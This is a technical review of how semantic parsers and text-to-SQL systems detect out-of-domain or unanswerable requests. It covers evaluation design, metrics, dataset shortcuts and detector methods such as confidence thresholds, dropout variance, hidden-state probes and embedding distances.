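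Bacciu and colleagues excluded programs that failed to run when computing the scores. Only about 7% of the commands produced a runnable program, so the out-of-domain test shrinks to roughly 2,600 commands, or 13% of the scored inputs.

### Reasons for each separation

The known and unknown symbols must not overlap, because a question about "cause of death" would be in-domain if the parser had trained on that symbol.

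The detector's three groups of unknown symbols must differ so that it cannot score well by memorising topics, which made the reject symbol fail. For the same reason, Bacciu and colleagues spread the gaps over many symbols, choosing rare ones so that the parser lost few training questions. The paper gives the cut-off as two occurrences, which cannot mean two questions, since the detector's sets contain about 54 gap questions per symbol. Anyone repeating the procedure will have to choose their own cut-off. It would also be wise to use more than ten symbols in the development set, because they are used to choose between versions of the detector.

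The detector's data excludes the parser's training sentences because a parser may behave differently on sentences it has trained on. If those sentences supplied the "accept" examples, the detector could learn to recognise them and reject valid new questions. The risk was probably modest in this experiment, since the parser made three passes over its training data and had an error rate of 11.0% on both training and test questions. Its confidence may still have differed between the two sets, though, and a parser trained for longer would memorise more. The method needs a large dataset, as Bacciu and colleagues acknowledge, because a fifth of the questions go to the detector instead of the parser.

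Of the parser's runnable programs, 93% returned the right answer, but only 85% matched the annotated program exactly. Some of the 8% that returned the right answer without matching are valid programs written another way, and others probably got there by luck. The test's designers should also state which of these they label as errors.

A general-purpose language model that is given the schema in its prompt needs no retraining for such a test, because deleting a relation from the schema makes questions about that relation out-of-domain. However, the tester cannot control the model's earlier training. TOPv2 has been public since 2020, so a current model may well have been trained on it. In that case, the out-of-domain class is unseen only in the sense that it is absent from the data used to build and tune the detector.

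### Out-of-domain sentences in the development set

Bacciu and colleagues kept TOPv2 out of the detector's training data to measure zero-shot detection. But according to their paper, the validation set they used to choose the final detector contained out-of-domain sentences, as did the test set. They stopped training when macro-F1 on the validation set no longer improved, and kept the version with the highest score.

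The published dataset sizes, however, suggest that commands had no part in model selection, though the paper does not confirm this. The listed development set has 546 answerable questions and 546 ontology gaps, with no mention of commands, and the statistics for the TOPv2 sentences list only a test set. If commands did play a part, the detector's builders chose it partly for how well it refused commands, even though it never trained on one. Anyone who cites the result as zero-shot should check in the released code which sentences enter the development score, or rerun the selection without commands.

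### Grades of zero-shot

Researchers use "zero-shot" for tests that differ in how much the detector's builders knew about the class it has to refuse.

The strictest test allows no negative examples of any kind. The builder has only in-domain inputs and uses them to set the threshold, for instance so that the detector accepts 95% of a held-out sample. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) uses a slightly different setting, in which no data of either class changes the language model's parameters. The detector still needs in-domain examples because it scores an input by its distance from them.

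A looser test lets the detector train on negatives of a different kind from those in the test. Bacciu and colleagues trained their detector on ontology gaps and parser errors before testing it on commands, so it had already learned what some wrong programs look like inside the parser. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses "zero-shot" for a wrong-answer detector that was trained on general-knowledge questions and tested on biomedical ones. The topic was new to the detector, but it had already trained on wrong answers.

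In the loosest version, the builder uses out-of-domain examples only to choose a threshold or decide when to stop training. Although the detector doesn't learn from these examples directly, a threshold that suits one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed a test for image classifiers that uses three datasets. One supplies the normal images, another the outliers for setting the threshold, and a third the outliers for the final score. The two sets of outliers should have no classes in common, and the tester repeats the experiment with every combination of datasets and averages the results. Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such combinations and found that, by comparison, the usual design of using one set of outliers for both purposes gave misleadingly good results. They also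 found that the detectors of the time performed close to chance on realistic, high-resolution images.

TOPv2 allows the same design, since a tester could set the threshold with alarm commands and measure performance on the other seven domains. The test domains should differ as much as possible from the one used to set the threshold, and reminder commands, for example, are fairly similar to alarm commands.

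### Familiar and unseen gaps in GrailQAbility

GrailQAbility, the dataset that Patidar and colleagues made by deleting parts of a knowledge base, uses another definition. Its training set contains 23,933 answerable questions and 11,350 unanswerable ones, so a parser can learn from examples that some questions have no answer. An unanswerable test question is familiar if every missing element it needs was also needed by unanswerable training questions of the same category (type, relation, entity or fact). Otherwise it is zero-shot. For example, a question that needs the deleted relation "located in" is zero-shot if no unanswerable training question needed it. About 53% of the 3,358 unanswerable test questions are zero-shot.

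This corresponds to Bacciu and colleagues' test on ontology gaps, where the missing symbols are new but the class is not. It does not correspond to their test on commands, and GrailQAbility contains no irrelevant requests. It is also less strict about tuning, because Patidar and colleagues set thresholds on a development set that includes zero-shot questions, and their definition allows development and test questions to lack the same element.

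Even so, the parsers did much worse on zero-shot questions than on familiar ones. Exact match, the measure used here, requires the parser to report that no program exists or, if only data are missing, to write the correct program. TIARA, the best of three parsers from 2021 and 2022, fell from 78.7% on familiar questions to 62.0% on zero-shot ones. RnG-KBQA fell from 75.9% to 59.5%, and ReTraCk from 66.6% to 45.7%. Scoring only the answers shrinks TIARA's drop to six points, from an F1 of 94.5 to 88.5. This makes the parsers look better because a wrong program that returns nothing gets full credit when the correct response is "no answer".

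Patidar and colleagues also separated zero-shot questions by whether they contained anything familiar. RnG-KBQA scored 86.7% on questions that need no type or relation found in the answerable training questions, and 71.0% on those that combine a missing element with at least one familiar type or relation. (Both figures exceed its overall zero-shot score, so the comparison evidently covers only some of the questions, probably those with missing types and relations.) The familiar part seems to make the parser more likely to treat the question as answerable. A test made up only of unrelated commands would not reveal this difficulty.

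### Measures on a small example

Suppose a tester sends 100 out-of-domain and 100 in-domain inputs to a detector and gets these results:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain | 90 | 10 |
| In-domain | 5 | 95 |

- Recall for refusing is the share of out-of-domain inputs that the detector refuses, 90/100 = 0.90.
- Precision for refusing is the share of refusals that are right, 90/95 = 0.947.
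- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.923 for refusing. For accepting, the precision is 95/105 = 0.905, the recall is 0.95 and the F1 is 0.927.
- Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.925.

AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-domain input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-domain one, with ties counting half. The table has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. If the detector's only scores are "refuse" and "accept", it puts 90 × 95 = 8,550 pairs in the right order and 10 × 5 = 50 in the wrong order, and the other 1,400 are ties, so the AUROC is (8,550 + 700)/10,000 = 0.925. Most detectors give finer scores, which break the ties, so calculating their AUROC requires the scores themselves.

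The false-alarm rate at fixed recall describes a single threshold, and its definition in the literature depends on which class is treated as positive. Lang and colleagues note that this is usually the in-domain class. Under that convention, the tester sets the threshold to accept 95% of in-domain inputs and reports the share of out-of-domain inputs that are also accepted, which is 10% in the table. If the out-of-domain class is positive, the tester instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-domain inputs and reports the share of in-domain inputs that are falsely refused. If catching five more commands raised false refusals from 5 to 12, that share would be 12%. A report should specify which class is positive, because FPR95 can refer to either measure.

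AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can be high even when a detector performs poorly at the threshold actually used. In one of Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, a detector for recognising unfamiliar categories of news had an AUROC of 0.925. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-domain articles, it also accepted 46.5% of the out-of-domain ones.

### The effect of rare out-of-domain inputs

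Half the inputs in the example are out-of-domain, which would be unusual in real traffic. Let r be the recall for refusing, f the rate of false refusals and π the share of out-of-domain inputs. Then

`precision = r × π / (r × π + f × (1 − π))`

If 2% of 10,000 inputs are out-of-domain, the same detector refuses 180 of those 200, but it also refuses 490 (5%) of the 9,800 in-domain questions, which the system could have answered. Only 180 of its 670 refusals are correct, so its precision drops from 0.947 to 0.269.

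| Share out-of-domain | Precision for refusing | Recall for refusing | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 13% | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.886 | 0.944 |
| 4% | 0.429 | 0.90 | 0.776 | 0.948 |
| 2% | 0.269 | 0.90 | 0.694 | 0.949 |

Accuracy rises as the detector becomes less useful. When 2% of inputs are out-of-domain, a system that accepts every input would be more accurate than the detector, at 98%. AUROC stays at 0.925 throughout because it compares pairs of inputs, one from each class.

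The middle rows match the tests of Bacciu and colleagues, in which commands made up about 13% of the scored inputs and ontology gaps about 4%. A detector with the same recall and the same rate of false refusals on both tests would have a macro-F1 of 0.89 on commands and 0.78 on ontology gaps, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Half of their development set was ontology gaps, which favours a detector that refuses more readily than is best for the test score.

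The share of positives can vary widely between test sets. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting wrong answers from language models, 2.5% of answers were wrong on a set of commonsense questions and 93% on a set of deliberately misleading science questions. A rule that flags every answer would have a precision of 0.025 on the first set and 0.93 on the second.

It is therefore best to publish the recall and the rate of false refusals separately, so that readers can work out the precision for their own traffic. The formula also shows that, to reach a precision of 0.90 when 2% of inputs are out-of-domain, the example detector could refuse only about 0.2% of in-domain inputs. At that rate, a test with 500 in-domain questions would produce about one false refusal on average, which is too few to measure the rate. A test with 17,524 would produce about 36.

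### Shortcuts between datasets

Bacciu and colleagues illustrate the two classes with "In what state does the Pope live?" and "Set an alarm at 8 am for Monday!" Besides requesting different things, these differ in grammatical mood, punctuation and vocabulary, and two datasets may also differ in average length. A detector could score well by responding to any of these surface differences rather than to whether the system can handle the request. Keeping commands out of training does not prevent this, because a detector can react to any unusual style.

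The risk depends on how the tester obtained the out-of-domain inputs. Lang and colleagues describe three methods: paying people to write or label inputs, withholding some classes of an existing dataset, and borrowing sentences from another dataset. Borrowing is the cheapest, but it brings in all the differences between the two datasets.

Uppaal and colleagues' results show how large these differences can be. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, without adapting it to any task, and scored each text by its distance from in-domain examples. The AUROC was 1.000 when the in-domain texts were posts to internet newsgroups and the out-of-domain texts were requests to an assistant. When both classes were news articles and only the categories differed, it fell to 0.816 with one distance measure and 0.550, barely better than chance, with another.

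Another of their experiments used two sets of texts, both labelled for positive or negative sentiment. Only the source differed, yet the detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.967 or 0.996, depending on the measure. A sentiment classifier might have handled many of the texts that the detector flagged. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) calls such a change in source or style a background shift, and the appearance of new classes a semantic shift. A detector of unsupported requests should respond to semantic shift, but commands borrowed from another dataset differ from encyclopaedic questions in both ways.

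Larger models showed a similar contrast. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA had an AUROC of 0.997 when the out-of-domain texts came from other datasets, and 0.895 when they were banking requests with unfamiliar intents. The false-alarm rate at 95% recall was 0 in the first test and 0.68 in the second. The in-domain data also differed between these tests, so the distance between in-domain and out-of-domain texts may not account for the whole change.

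A single out-of-domain set is not enough. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) grades its sets by their similarity to the in-domain news articles. Tweets on similar topics are near, reviews of films and restaurants are far, and a language-identification dataset forms a separate category. For a question-answering system, the near set might contain requests to edit a fact, and the far set might contain household commands.

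### Controls that expose a shortcut

The simplest control is to train three classifiers to tell the two datasets apart, one using only the number of words, one using only the first word, and one using all the words without their order. These classifiers may train on out-of-domain sentences, since they are only meant to measure how easily the two datasets can be separated. If word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.95, a detector's 0.95 on the same test is weak evidence that it can recognize what belongs to the task. Bacciu and colleagues' published results include no such classifier; all their baselines use the parser's output or internal signals. The control should include only the scored commands, since those with runnable programs may be the ones that most resemble questions.

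Length alone can be surprisingly good at detecting wrong answers from language models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures, such as the average length of a model's answers and how much that length varies, matched or beat elaborate detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length predicted false statements with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and two facts about the query raised this only to 0.858. On narrowly targeted questions, where all the responses were short, length did not help (AUROC 0.449). For a parser, the test should check the length of the program as well as the length of the sentence, since confidence scores can depend on program length.

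If length separates the classes, one can compare inputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides its outputs into four equal groups by length. Its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length cannot explain most of its success. The AUROC fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31 examples and the margin of error was 0.08.

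A detector that uses the parser's internal signals needs a further control, because those signals also encode the topic and form of the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They passed questions through a small text encoder with no access to LLaMA and trained a classifier on its output. The classifier still achieved an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

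On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, a detector that used LLaMA's hidden states scored 0.888, only six points more than the encoder. Seo and colleagues then regrouped the questions so that training and test covered different subject areas. The encoder's score fell to 0.576 and the detector's to 0.703. Much of the detector's original score had therefore come from recognising the subject, but LLaMA's hidden states still added 13 points. For a parser, a similar comparison would train a small encoder on the same answerable questions and ontology gaps as the detector, then test both on commands. Similar scores would mean that the parser's signals had added nothing.

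To separate mood from content, one can vary them independently:

| | Phrased as a question | Phrased as a command |
|---|---|---|
| In domain | "What is the capital of France?" | "Tell me the capital of France" |
| Out-of-domain | "Can you turn on the lights?" | "Switch on the lights!" |

A detector that responds to the request will refuse the bottom row, while one that responds to mood will refuse the right-hand column. The ordinary test includes only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where both detectors do equally well. A tester can fill the other two cells by rewriting a few hundred sentences from each dataset, and should report the refusal rate for each cell. Adding answerable questions from a different source also helps check for background shift, because a detector that refuses many of them is responding to the dataset.

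Bacciu and colleagues created their ontology gaps by withholding relations from a single dataset. This removes most differences of source and style, since all the questions come from the same collection. Differences of topic remain, because all the questions about a withheld relation share a topic. Repeating the test with different relations withheld shows how much the result depends on which ones are chosen.

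## Detectors that read the parser's own signals

As a semantic parser writes a program, it computes many internal values, including token probabilities and hidden-layer outputs. A detector can use these values to decide whether the system should deliver the answer. If the values change in a similar way whenever the ontology lacks what a request needs, a detector trained on one kind of failure might also catch another. Bacciu and colleagues tested this by training a small network on ontology gaps and applying it to commands. Judging from their published scores, the network stopped a little over a third of the runnable programs the parser wrote for commands.

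### Confidence, dropout and activations

The simplest signal is the parser's confidence, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Bacciu and colleagues took candidate cut-offs from the scores in the detector's training set and chose 0.985 because it worked best on the development set.

Another signal comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and measures how much the result changes:

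1. Run the parser 30 times on the same sentence, with a different random selection of units switched off each time.
2. Compute the confidence c of each run.
3. Take the variance of the 30 values, `Σ (cᵢ − mean)² / 30`.

A large variance is supposed to indicate an uncertain parse, because small disturbances change the parser's result. Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, adapted the technique to parsers. They tested it on a parser that turns requests such as "email me if the window opens" into if-then rules, and on one that turns descriptions into lines of Python. For the rules, dropout variance had a correlation of 0.59 with the quality of the output, against 0.52 for the probability of the whole program. For Python, the figures were 0.76 and 0.73. They note that most of their test inputs were in-domain, so these results show how well the scores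 predict parser errors, rather than how well they detect out-of-domain inputs.

Variance did much worse on unfamiliar questions. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages on a set of questions, half of which came from other datasets. The model could decline questions, but 80% of the answers it gave had to be right. When it declined the questions with the highest dropout variance, it could answer only 24.5% of the set. When it used the average of the same 30 probabilities instead, it could answer 57.5%. With a single run without dropout, it could answer 48.2%.

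Variance can mislead. Suppose a correct program gets confidences of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 over five runs, and a wrong one gets 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61. The variance is 0.0002 for the correct program and 0.00004 for the wrong one, so a detector based on variance would rate the wrong program as more reliable. Average confidence ranks the correct program first, at 0.98 to 0.60.

The last signal is the activations of the encoder, the part of the parser that processes the sentence before the parser generates a program. An activation is the output of one unit for one token. Sentences differ in length, so Bacciu and colleagues reduced each unit to one number, the variance of its activations across the tokens of the sentence. If a unit has the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 on the four words of "Switch on the lights", its variance is 0.025. The variance would be the same for the values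 5.2, 5.4, 5.1 and 5.5, or for the original values in a different order, so this method loses both the level and the order of the activations. Bacciu and colleagues list this way of pooling activations as a limitation.

### The detection network

Bacciu and colleagues combined the signals into one list of numbers and trained a network to predict from it whether the parser's program was right. The network has an attention layer, which weighs parts of the input against one another, followed by layers of 1,024 and 128 units and a two-class output, accept or refuse. They trained it on answerable questions and ontology gaps, including those whose programs failed to run, but not on commands.

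The network needs about 184,000 arithmetic operations per input, compared with 2.49 billion for the parser, a version of the 2019 language model BART. Confidence and activations require almost no extra computation because the parser produces them anyway, whereas dropout requires 30 more runs.

Kamath and colleagues had already tried a similar approach on question answering. They trained a small classifier on the original dataset and one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on another unfamiliar one. Averaged over 20 such pairings, the model could answer 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 53.7% when the classifier was trained on the original dataset alone. This gain was small, and it was largest when the two unfamiliar datasets resembled each other. The classifier was poor at recognising questions that had no answer in the passage, scoring 54.0% on a test where always making the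 more common prediction would score 48.9%.

### Scores on commands, gaps and parser errors

The table gives each detector's macro-F1, calculated only on programs that ran. The network's scores are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

| Detector | Commands | Ontology gaps | Parser errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser with a reject symbol | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.471 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.456 | 0.480 | 0.653 |
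| Dropout threshold | 0.428 | 0.452 | 0.439 |
| Network: activations | 0.466 | 0.498 | 0.474 |
| Network: confidence | 0.552 | 0.648 | 0.591 |
| Network: dropout | 0.541 | 0.490 | 0.471 |
| Network: confidence and dropout | 0.537 | 0.654 | 0.617 |
| Network: activations and dropout | 0.466 | 0.496 | 0.474 |
| Network: activations and confidence | 0.703 | 0.701 | 0.643 |
| Network: all three | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.660 |

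A system that accepts everything scores 0.466 on commands. The reject symbol and the activations alone did no better, and both thresholds did worse. Activations and confidence together scored 0.703, well above any other combination. Adding dropout to this pair raised the score slightly for parser errors but lowered it for commands and gaps, so there is little reason to do the 30 extra runs.

The best score for commands had a standard deviation of 0.086 across the ten runs, against 0.030 for ontology gaps. Every run is trained to recognise gaps, but nothing in the training determines how the network treats commands, so the greater variation there is unsurprising. A single run could easily produce a detector that scores 0.62 or 0.79 on commands. Its gap score may not show which, so it is worth training several detectors and testing each on a set of unrelated requests.

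### How many commands the best detector caught

Macro-F1 does not show how many wrong answers reach users. Bacciu and colleagues did not publish those counts, so the figures below are rough estimates based on the averages in their tables.

The calculation starts with the system that accepts everything, which has a macro-precision of 0.436. It never refuses, so its precision for refusing counts as zero, and its precision for accepting must be 2 × 0.436 = 0.872. About 87% of the scored programs therefore came from in-domain questions. The test had 17,524 such questions, which makes the total about 17,524 / 0.872 = 20,100 and leaves roughly 2,570 commands. That is 7% of the 35,420 commands in the test. (If the 17,524 includes questions whose programs did not run, the number of commands falls to about 2,380, which is still 7%.)

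For the best detector, let r be the share of runnable commands it refused and f the share of good outputs it refused. Its macro-recall was 0.662, so

`(r + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.662`, which gives `r − f = 0.324`.

Its macro-precision was 0.760, so

`½ × [0.128r / (0.128r + 0.872f) + 0.872(1 − f) / (0.872(1 − f) + 0.128(1 − r))] = 0.760`.

The solution, r ≈ 0.36 and f ≈ 0.034, means that the detector refused about 920 of the 2,570 commands and let about 1,650 through. It also refused about 600 of the 17,524 good outputs, so about three in five of its refusals were correct.

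This calculation is approximate because it treats the averages of ten runs as if they came from one detector. Two checks suggest the approximation is close enough. These values of r and f give a macro-F1 of 0.69, near the published 0.703. The same calculation for the ontology-gap test, which uses nearly the same in-domain questions, gives an f of 0.031.

On ontology gaps, the calculation gives an r of about 0.46. The detector therefore caught almost half of the runnable programs for gaps, but little more than a third of those for commands. Its macro-F1 was still 0.70 on both, because commands made up a larger share of their test than gaps did of theirs.

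The system avoids answering commands mainly because their programs seldom run. Of the 35,420 commands, about 32,850 produced a program that failed. The detector stopped 920 more, which reduced the share that led to an answer from 7.3% to 4.7%. For ontology gaps, the detector reduced that share from 46% to about 25%, so it prevented far more wrong answers per hundred inputs than it did for commands.

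The thresholds look worse in these terms than their macro-F1 scores suggest. The confidence threshold caught about 29% of parser errors but almost no runnable commands or gaps, and it refused about 3.6% of good outputs. The dropout threshold refused about 14% of good outputs and caught almost nothing in any category. Low confidence thus helped flag cases where the parser chose badly among the symbols it had, but not cases where the right symbol was missing.

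If the threshold caught no gaps, nearly all the runnable programs for gaps must have scored above 0.985. It is therefore hard to explain how the network that received only confidence scored 0.648 on gaps, apparently without refusing more good outputs than the threshold did. The network may have learned to refuse a band of high scores, or its confidence input may have contained more than the single number. Anyone repeating the experiment should plot confidence for each type of input before choosing a rule.

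### Why confidence and activations work only together

Bacciu and colleagues do not explain why activations were useless alone but valuable alongside confidence. A likely reason is that the normal confidence score depends on the kind of sentence. Suppose that correct programs usually score 0.999 for simple lookups and 0.985 for long comparisons. A score of 0.985 is then suspicious for a lookup but normal for a comparison, and a fixed threshold treats both alike. Activations can identify the kind of sentence, but they cannot show whether the program is right because the encoder produces them before the parser writes the program.

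The classifier of Kamath and colleagues behaved similarly. Its inputs were the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the answer and the passage. Passage length differs between datasets, so it roughly indicates which dataset a question came from. Removing passage length reduced the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Keeping only the two lengths reduced that share to 24.6%.

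Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They trained a model to summarise BBC news and asked people to rate its summaries of BBC articles, other news, online stories and chat conversations. They compared the ratings with the model's confidence and with a distance score, which measures how far the model's hidden states are from those for its training data. The table gives each measure's Kendall rank correlation with the ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

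| Signal | BBC articles only | All sources |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of hidden states for the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, added by rank | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Within the BBC articles, the hidden states were almost no help in predicting quality. Across all sources, they predicted it better than confidence did because they showed which texts were unfamiliar. Confidence worked better within the BBC articles than across sources, and its correlation with the ratings fell to 0.068 on the chat conversations.

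The hidden states were useful alone in Ren and colleagues' study once unfamiliar texts were included, but not in Bacciu and colleagues' test on commands. The difference may lie in the training. Ren and colleagues designed their score to recognise unfamiliar material by comparing the hidden states with those for a large collection of general web text. Bacciu and colleagues' network was trained to separate answerable questions from ontology gaps, which come from the same dataset and which an encoder represents in much the same way. With activations alone, it found no usable difference and accepted nearly everything. Commands may well have produced unusual activations, but the network had never learned to reject inputs on that basis. With confidence added, it learned a rule that worked on gaps and also happened to reject some commands.

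This explanation fits the scores, but no experiment has separated it from the alternatives. A network given activations may also fail because there are many activations and relatively few examples it should refuse, or because taking the variance across tokens discards useful information. Repeating the experiment with average activations instead of variances would be an easy way to test the last possibility.

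### Earlier evidence that detection is easy

Bacciu and colleagues write in their introduction that parsers can already detect out-of-domain inputs with high performance. This is hard to reconcile with a detector that misses nearly two-thirds of the runnable ones. They cite the survey by Lang and colleagues and *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing* (Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer, 2021). The second is about parsers but studies a different problem.

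Lukovnikov and colleagues tried to detect inputs that combine familiar elements in new ways. In one of their tests, a parser learns "jump" by itself and "run twice", and then has to translate "jump twice". Every such input has a correct program made of symbols the parser knows. Under the two-question labelling procedure, these inputs are therefore in domain, and a wrong program for one is a parser error.

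Their detectors did perform well on this task. On CFQ, a large set of artificial questions paired with SPARQL queries, they measured the entropy of the parser's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Averaged over the program, this entropy separated new combinations from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.929. Averaging the predictions of five dropout runs before computing the entropy raised the AUROC to 0.950, and averaging those of six separately trained parsers of two designs raised it to 0.967. Dropout may have helped because they used it to improve the predictions rather than to compute a variance.

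A high score on their test can be undesirable. On one set of new combinations, built around the phrase "turn left", a single transformer parser produced correct programs for 90% of the inputs, but the test still counted every input as one to detect. Five such parsers together detected these inputs with an AUROC of 0.985. A system that refused the inputs they flagged would reject many correct programs.

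The results also differ in what they include. Lukovnikov and colleagues scored every output, while Bacciu and colleagues removed programs that failed to run, which excluded the easiest 93% of commands. Counting those as caught, their complete system stops about 95% of commands, which could fairly be called high performance. But nearly all of these are caught by running the program, and a parser with grammar-constrained decoding would lose much of that benefit.

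### Newer confidence scores for text-to-SQL

More recent work on text-to-SQL has tried to improve the confidence score itself. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) scores each query by the entropy of its most uncertain token instead of an average. This requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. ChatGPT does not provide them, so for a system built on it the paper uses an average over the generated tokens.

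*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) compares seven methods and introduces one that excludes uninformative tokens and focuses on those that name tables and columns. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, reports that systems now also sample several queries and measure their agreement, or run the queries and compare the results. Running the queries improves detection but takes longer and requires a safe place to execute SQL.

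These refinements still rely on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) found that models often give high probability to wrong table and column names. The paper therefore trains a classifier on each layer's hidden states to detect where the output first departs from the correct one, so the system can stop before it completes the query.

### LatentRefusal

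Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, apply the detector even earlier, before the model has written any SQL. (Their first author is not the Ren of the 2022 study on summaries.) The method works as follows:

1. Put the database schema and the user's question into a prompt for an ordinary language model, whose parameters stay fixed.
2. Let the model process the prompt once, and take the hidden states of every token at one middle layer.
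3. Pass them to a smaller network, called a probe, which estimates the probability that the database can answer the question.
4. Refuse if the probability is below a threshold. Otherwise, let the model write the query.

The probe has 19 million parameters and adds about two milliseconds. Unlike a parser with a built-in ontology, this parser receives the schema in its prompt. The schema may take up most of the prompt, while the evidence that a question is unanswerable may be a single word that matches no column. The probe therefore passes the tokens through four attention layers before averaging them, and each layer has an extra branch meant to suppress irrelevant parts of the schema.

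Ren and colleagues tested LatentRefusal with two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, on four datasets. Two contain text-to-SQL questions, one contains reading-comprehension questions, and one is a private collection of business questions in Chinese. LatentRefusal had an average F1 of 88.5% with Llama and 88.8% with Qwen.

The method is supervised and needs about 300 questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable for each deployment. Training takes about ten minutes on one A100 GPU. In the main experiment, a separate probe was trained on each dataset and tested on other questions from it, so the scores do not measure zero-shot detection in the sense of Bacciu and colleagues' test on commands.

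The same experiment included methods that learn little or nothing from labelled questions, though all of them used development data to set a threshold:

| Method | How it scores a question | Labelled examples | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Finds a direction in the hidden states that separates "yes" from "no" | none | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| Self-evaluation | Takes the model's own probability that the question is answerable | four, in the prompt | 68.2 | 68.0 |
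| Semantic entropy | Samples ten outputs and measures how far they disagree | none | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| Eigenscore | Measures the spread of hidden states over ten sampled outputs | none | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| SAPLMA | Trains a simple classifier on the last token's hidden states | training set | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| LatentRefusal | Trains the attention probe | training set | 88.5 | 88.8 |

Labels account for most of the difference, since SAPLMA also beats every label-free method by a wide margin. The gap between semantic entropy and LatentRefusal is larger without the reading-comprehension set, on which semantic entropy did well. On the other three datasets, semantic entropy averages 65.8% with Qwen and LatentRefusal 88.9%. Semantic entropy might have scored somewhat better if Ren and colleagues had run the sampled queries instead of comparing their text, because two queries with the same meaning could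 count as a disagreement.

F1 makes all these methods look better than they are. On the text-to-SQL dataset TriageSQL, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the test questions were answerable. A detector that gave every question the same verdict could therefore have an F1 of 66.7%, and semantic entropy did no better, with 66.7% on Llama and 66.6% on Qwen. LatentRefusal's 87.1% with Qwen combines a recall of 99.8% with a precision of 77.2%, so it misjudged about 30% of one class. The paper does not make clear which class it counts as positive. If unanswerable questions are positive, the probe refused about 30% of the answerable ones. If answerable questions are positive, it accepted about 30% of the unanswerable ones.

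The form of the probe also mattered a lot in the TriageSQL tests. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the pooled hidden states, scored 70.4%, barely above the constant verdict. A probe that processes the tokens before averaging them scored 85.4%, and adding the extra branch raised this to 87.1%. Ren and colleagues credit the branch for the improvement over the linear probe, but its 1.7 points could be chance on 300 test questions. The much larger gain from processing the tokens is some evidence that Bacciu and colleagues lost useful information by pooling the activations first, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

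*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also improves on linear probes. It trains a few extra input vectors that the model processes along with the text, and reports the improvement on new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

The main weakness that Ren and colleagues acknowledge is transfer to a new domain. Their probe needs retraining for each deployment, and they leave a universal one to future work. They also did not withhold any one type of unanswerable question from training. A tester could train such a probe on questions about missing columns, then apply it to requests such as "Switch on the lights!" to see whether it detects commands without having been trained on them. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, so it suits models that an organisation runs itself but cannot be added to one available only through a provider's interface.

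## Detectors that compare the input with in-domain text

A detector can also ignore the parser and use only the user's sentence. If "Switch on the lights!" resembles nothing in the parser's training data, that is a reason to reject it before the parser produces any output. This kind of detector works with any parser, even one available only through a provider's API. It needs only examples of sentences the system supports, and anyone who has trained a parser already has thousands of them.

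This approach can misjudge inputs because a sentence's wording doesn't always show whether the system can handle it. A supported request may be worded unusually, and a question about a relation the system lacks may look ordinary.

### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance

The detector first uses a language model to turn each sentence into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (often 768). Sentences with similar wording or meaning tend to have embeddings that are close together, so the detector can use the distance between two embeddings to estimate how different the sentences are.

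The nearest-neighbour method stores the embeddings of all the in-domain sentences. Uppaal and colleagues scale every embedding to length one and use the distance between the new embedding z and its k-th closest stored embedding z_k:

`score = ‖z − z_k‖`

A high score suggests that the input is out-of-domain. The Mahalanobis method stores only the mean μ of the in-domain embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction.

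`score = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)`

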